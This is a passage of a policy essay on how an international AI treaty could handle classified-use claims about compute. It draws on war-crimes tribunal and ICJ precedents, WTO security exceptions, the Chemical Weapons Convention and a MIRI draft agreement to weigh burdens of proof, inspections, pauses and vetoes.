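An AI agreement could copy this almost directly for contracts, staff lists and data center logs. The examiner would need technical help, and the two sides would have to agree on someone they both trusted. That would be hard for the United States and China, but perhaps easier than agreeing on a sealed box. The drafters would also have to write the duty to produce evidence into the text, because an AI agreement would have only the powers its members gave it. The tribunal, by contrast, got its power from the UN Security Council, which can bind states without their consent.

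The Blaškić case also shows why a missing document is poor evidence of guilt. The commander was convicted in 2000 and sentenced to 45 years. Papers from Croatian archives that became available only afterward helped the defense, and in 2004 the tribunal cut the sentence to nine years.

### Serbia's redacted defense records

Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide before the International Court of Justice. Important evidence lay in the minutes of the Supreme Defense Council, which directed the Yugoslav army during the war. Serbia had given these minutes to the ICTY, but the versions Bosnia could see had sections blacked out for national security reasons.

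Bosnia asked the court to order full copies of the redacted documents. Its lawyer, Sakib Softic, says in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the court declined because it already had enough evidence. The International Court of Justice (2007) then found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and had not fully cooperated with the ICTY. The court said it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that it draw its own conclusions from the redactions, but did not say whether it had drawn any.

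The court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat al-Khasawneh, dissented. According to IWPR, he argued that the court had the power to demand the documents, and that they could reasonably have been expected to help answer the central questions. If the court did not demand them, he thought it should have moved the burden of proof to Serbia or allowed Bosnia more generous inferences, as it had allowed Britain in 1949.

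The dissent seems right about this. The majority left Bosnia with the full burden of proof but without the evidence most likely to meet it. The security claim was also doubtful. According to a press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, lawyers involved said that Belgrade openly wanted the records edited so they would not harm its case at the International Court of Justice. ICTY prosecutors needed two years of talks, court orders and diplomatic pressure to get the minutes.

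Closed review therefore has a weakness that the Blaškić judges did not address. A state can show its secrets to one body under a promise of confidentiality, then cite that confidentiality to withhold them from another. If a technical examiner saw evidence of a banned run in Hall 3, an AI agreement would need a rule that sends the finding, but not the secret, to whoever decides the case.

### How far a state can judge its own security

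Many treaties contain a security exception that a state may invoke if it "considers" doing so necessary. Two rulings show that judges can review part of the state's decision even under such self-judging clauses.

Djibouti v. France (2008) concerned France's refusal to give Djibouti its file on the investigation into the 1995 death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. A treaty between the two states allowed either to refuse a request for help if it considered that helping would probably harm its security or other essential interests. France refused because documents from its intelligence services appeared throughout the file. The International Court of Justice accepted that the clause gave France wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith.

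France's reasons for refusing were good enough, but it still broke the treaty, which required reasons for any refusal, because its letter to Djibouti gave none. The court added that merely citing the clause would not have been enough. A short explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other side change its request to avoid the problem. By this standard, answering only "classified" about Hall 3 would not be adequate. If the agency explained that the stored messages were the problem, inspectors could ask for readings of the traffic between chips instead.

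The other ruling came from a World Trade Organization panel in 2019. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Central Asia. It relied on a clause that lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the panel could not review its use of the clause at all. The United States, a third party in the case, also regarded such decisions as a state's own to make.

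The panel disagreed and divided the clause into parts:

- Whether an emergency existed was a question of fact, which the panel could decide for itself.
- Russia could largely define its own security interests, but had to do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they were real.
- The measures only had to be plausible as a way of protecting those interests.

Russia won, since its relations with Ukraine were close to war.

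Applied to compute, the panel's test of plausibility would stop very little. A government that runs a real translation service in Hall 3 would pass it easily, even if the chips had spent five days on a banned run. The useful lesson is that judges can enforce the factual conditions in a clause even when the rest is self-judging. Drafters could therefore write:

> A Party may withhold information it considers essential to its security, provided that the chips were at a notified site and the Party shows by an agreed method that the chips were not used for banned training.

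This invented clause lets the state decide what to keep secret, but not whether it has complied. The loose clause in the earlier section on permitted work let the state decide both.

The MIRI draft also has a self-judging clause, in Article XV, which lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Nobody reviews the state's reasons, but before leaving it must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

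### Three ways to assign the burden

An AI agreement could accept a claim of classified use unless someone disproves it, require the claimant to show compliance in some way, or presume a violation.

Accepting the claim follows the usual rule that the accuser must prove the accusation. This protects honest governments and stops a rival from using vague suspicions to learn what happens in a secret building. A state with good spies might sometimes disprove a false claim, but it might have to expose them to do so. The claimant also holds nearly all the evidence. The generous inferences allowed in the Corfu Channel case only partly solve this problem, because a careful cheater will leave few facts to infer from.

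Requiring the claimant to show compliance is closer to Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the text published by the OPCW, a state that receives a challenge inspection has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It may still protect unrelated secrets through managed access and propose other ways to establish the facts, but the inspectors' final report describes how much access and cooperation the state gave them.

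This puts the burden of proof on the only party that can meet it, and lets that party choose the least harmful way to do so. A ministry could offer power readings, random checks of hashed records or interviews, and nobody could insist on reading its messages. One objection is that "every reasonable effort" requires effort rather than success, so a government could cooperate politely for weeks and still leave the question open. An AI agreement could address this by requiring a result, such as the 95 percent chance of detection mentioned earlier. A more serious objection is that most of the methods are not ready, so an honest state might have no acceptable way to meet the burden. The chemical treaty offers little practical guidance here because its challenge inspections went unused for so long.

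The quickest and strictest rule would be to presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate with verification. Baker and colleagues note that such a refusal could count as a sign of a violation, as it can in nuclear nonproliferation. The rule would give governments a strong reason to plan their secret work so that it could be checked. But it would also punish honest governments that could not safely reveal their secrets, and a hostile state could exploit it by demanding access that it knew its rival would refuse.

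The MIRI draft does not go that far. Under Article II, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption covers only the aim, so inspectors must first establish that a training run exceeded the limits. After that, the ministry cannot defend itself by saying that the model was only for missile defense.

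The distinction matters because Article XII of the draft permits any member to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These can include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. If missing chip-hours were enough to presume a banned run, and a banned run were enough to presume the aim of superintelligence, an unexplained gap in a data center's accounts could become a legal ground for a military strike on it.

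The presumption about aim is reasonable for an agreement that applies regardless of purpose, but a presumption of breach is not. For deciding whether a breach occurred, the best of the three rules requires the claimant to show compliance by a method of its choice, provided that at least one workable method exists.

### One hundred claims

How much a failed check should count depends on the share of claims that are false. As an invented example, suppose that inspectors receive 100 classified-use claims, of which 5 are false. Their check passes 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones.

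| | True claims | False claims | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Passed | 85.5 | 1 | About 1% |
| Failed | 9.5 | 4 | About 30% |

The check catches four of the five false claims, but most of the claims that fail it are true, because honest claimants are much more common than dishonest ones. If the inspecting body treated every failure as a violation, it would be wrong about seven times in ten.

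A failed check makes a claim six times as likely to be false, which is a good reason to look further. If inspectors check the 13.5 failed claims again with the same error rates, about 4.2 will fail again, and 77 percent of those will be false. Of the claims that fail a third check, 96 percent will be false.

Those numbers hold only if the checks' errors are independent. If inefficient software makes an honest agency's accounts look wrong, it will do so every time inspectors repeat the calculation, so three failures are little more evidence than one. The later checks should therefore use different evidence, such as interviews after a failed power reading.

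Governments may also dispute the starting figure. If 20 of the 100 claims were false, 67 percent of the failures would be false claims, but if only one were false, the share would be 7 percent. Two governments that agree on how good the check is could therefore disagree about whether the same failure shows cheating, because one trusted the claimant less from the start. An agreement can reduce such disputes by fixing in advance what follows a failure.

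### What a refusal proves

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If inspectors demanded to read all the agency's files, most governments would refuse, honest or not. If 60 percent of honest claimants and 90 percent of dishonest ones refused, a refusal would raise the chance of a false claim only from 5 to about 7 percent.

Suppose that inspectors offer a sealed test that reveals only whether banned training took place. If 10 percent of honest claimants and 80 percent of dishonest ones refused it, a refusal would be as strong evidence as a failed check and would raise the chance that the claimant is dishonest to about 30 percent. The strength of an adverse inference therefore depends on how much protection the claimant turned down. Britain had no such protection available in 1949, which partly excuses the court's leniency. Croatia had less reason to refuse in 1997, because it was offered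 review by a single judge in a closed room.

Baker and colleagues also mention that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The state would then have broken its duty to cooperate, whatever the refusal conceals, and the agreement could attach a fixed consequence, such as keeping the chips off until the state accepts one of the offered tests. This would be fairer than inferring a secret training run from silence, and the violation would be much easier to prove.

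Counting a refusal against an intelligence agency would work badly if the tests were unsafe. An agency that had found a flaw in the sealed equipment would be right to refuse the test, and might not want to say why. The agreement would have to let the agency propose a different test of equal strength before the refusal counted against it.

### From clarification to penalties

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. In Hall 3, they might look like this:

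| Response | What happens in Hall 3 | When inspectors might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The agency explains the mismatch and preserves its records | After any failed check |
| Focused inquiry | Inspectors raise the number of random checks from 54 to 83 and interview some staff | If the explanation is inadequate |
| More intrusive checks | The sealed test reports more than yes or no, for example the size of the longest training run | If different kinds of evidence still conflict |
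| Temporary pause | The 2,400 chips go off, or run only in small groups with slow links | If a banned run may be continuing, or the agency refuses every test |
| Partial penalties | The state may not add classified chips for a year | After repeated failures without proof of a violation |

Clarification has the strongest legal precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another member's question and explain how the answer resolves the doubt. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires an acknowledgment within 36 hours and a clarification within five days. They shortened the period because AI develops quickly, and suggest that it may need to be shorter still.

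Even five days is slow, because a banned run on the agency's 2,400 chips that began when inspectors asked their question could be over by the time the answer arrived. The duty to preserve records should start at once, since the records may be the only trace of the run left. An honest agency would need little more than storage to comply.

A focused inquiry is expensive, which Baker and colleagues see as an advantage because it gives governments a reason to keep careful accounts. For the more intrusive checks, they suggest gradually widening the group of people who may examine the declarations, starting with the inspected side's own relevant employees. Foreign inspectors would read the inspected side's code only as the last step, since that would give up confidentiality altogether.

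Unlike a penalty, a pause does not require anyone to decide that the state is guilty. Among claims that fail one check, the table of 100 claims gives 9.5 true ones for every 4 false ones. Pausing the work behind all of them would make sense if letting a banned run continue did at least 2.4 times as much harm as interrupting honest work. Anyone who believes, as Scher and colleagues do, that such a run could contribute to human extinction will find that condition easy to meet, and would probably want to pause the work behind many claims that passed the check, too. Someone whose army depends on the translations will give more weight to the harm of interrupting them.

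The argument also assumes that a pause would stop the run. Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases and point out that pauses give assurance only about declared clusters. If the model is already finished, switching off the chips does nothing about copies of it. Running the chips in small groups with slow links would be a sensible compromise while an inquiry continues, because the agency could keep translating.

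Baker and colleagues propose applying penalties in part, or with some probability, to a government that commits many violations, each too ambiguous to punish alone. A record of past checks would help decide when to do this. An honest government that filed ten claims would expect one to fail, and would have just over a 1 percent chance of four or more failures if the errors were independent. Four failures would therefore justify restrictions even if inspectors could not prove any particular claim false. A persistent fault in the agency's software could produce the same pattern, so the agency should have a chance to find and correct it before restrictions begin.

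### When the claimant holds a veto

All this assumes a neutral party can order the next step. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus whether a state has violated the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. If the government in the 90-day case were American or Chinese, it could block a finding against itself.

It could also block much of the investigation. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, and the inspected state must approve the inspectors. Once the council agrees, the state has to open the site within 24 hours, but a council member with something to hide would not agree. A smaller country would have no such protection unless one of the two powers chose to defend it.

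Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council (31 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. The council decides other matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and no member has a veto. The inspectors' report goes to every member of the treaty without needing a vote.

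The MIRI draft's council would have two members, so excluding the accused would not work because the accuser would be the only judge. A larger council would help, and the draft allows for one, but the United States and China would have to agree to the expansion. They could instead ask a panel of experts, some chosen by each country and the rest chosen jointly, to report on the facts. The council would keep its veto over penalties, but neither country could stop the report.

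China and the United States have both resisted this sort of outside judgment before. IWPR reports that China was the only government to support Croatia in the Blaškić case. China argued that the final decision on whether a state had met its obligations belonged to the Security Council, where China has a veto. The United States took a similar position on trade in 2022, when it refused to remove tariffs on steel and aluminum after World Trade Organization panels rejected its security justification for them.

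A better way to deal with the veto is to change what happens in a deadlock. Under the MIRI draft, a training run that needs approval from both countries' inspectors does not happen if they deadlock, but chips suspected of a violation keep running. An agreement could treat classified computing like the training runs, by requiring a secret site to get a new certificate each month or shut down. A claimant could then no longer use its veto to keep a site running, because a veto could only block a certificate. The rival could abuse this rule by withholding certificates from honest sites, so certificates would have to depend on a fixed technical test.

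The government would still control the building and could leave the chips on. But it would then be breaking the agreement openly, and power meters would show that the chips were running.

No court or panel can force a major power to comply. After the Blaškić ruling, Croatia's ambassador told the news agency Hina that if a state ignored a binding order, the tribunal could only inform the Security Council. The MIRI draft relies instead on what the United States and China find out and do for themselves. Its technical body must give both countries all the information it collects, and each runs its own verification. If China rejected an American claim about Hall 3, the United States could veto a condemnation by the council but could not make China believe the claim.

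The weakest part of the design is what China could do next. It would need American consent to send inspectors to the site, but not to begin a Protective Action, which is more dangerous. Any member may start one on its own judgment, and the council reviews it only afterward. This is a weakness even though the draft treats such actions as a last resort and expects sanctions and appeals to the Security Council to come first, except in emergencies.

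In the Corfu Channel case, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes three weeks after the explosions, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The court unanimously held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. It reasoned that a right to seize evidence by force would belong in practice to the most powerful states. The members of an AI agreement could consent to such actions in advance, as proposed in the MIRI draft, but between two nuclear powers, an inspection that neither could block would be much safer.
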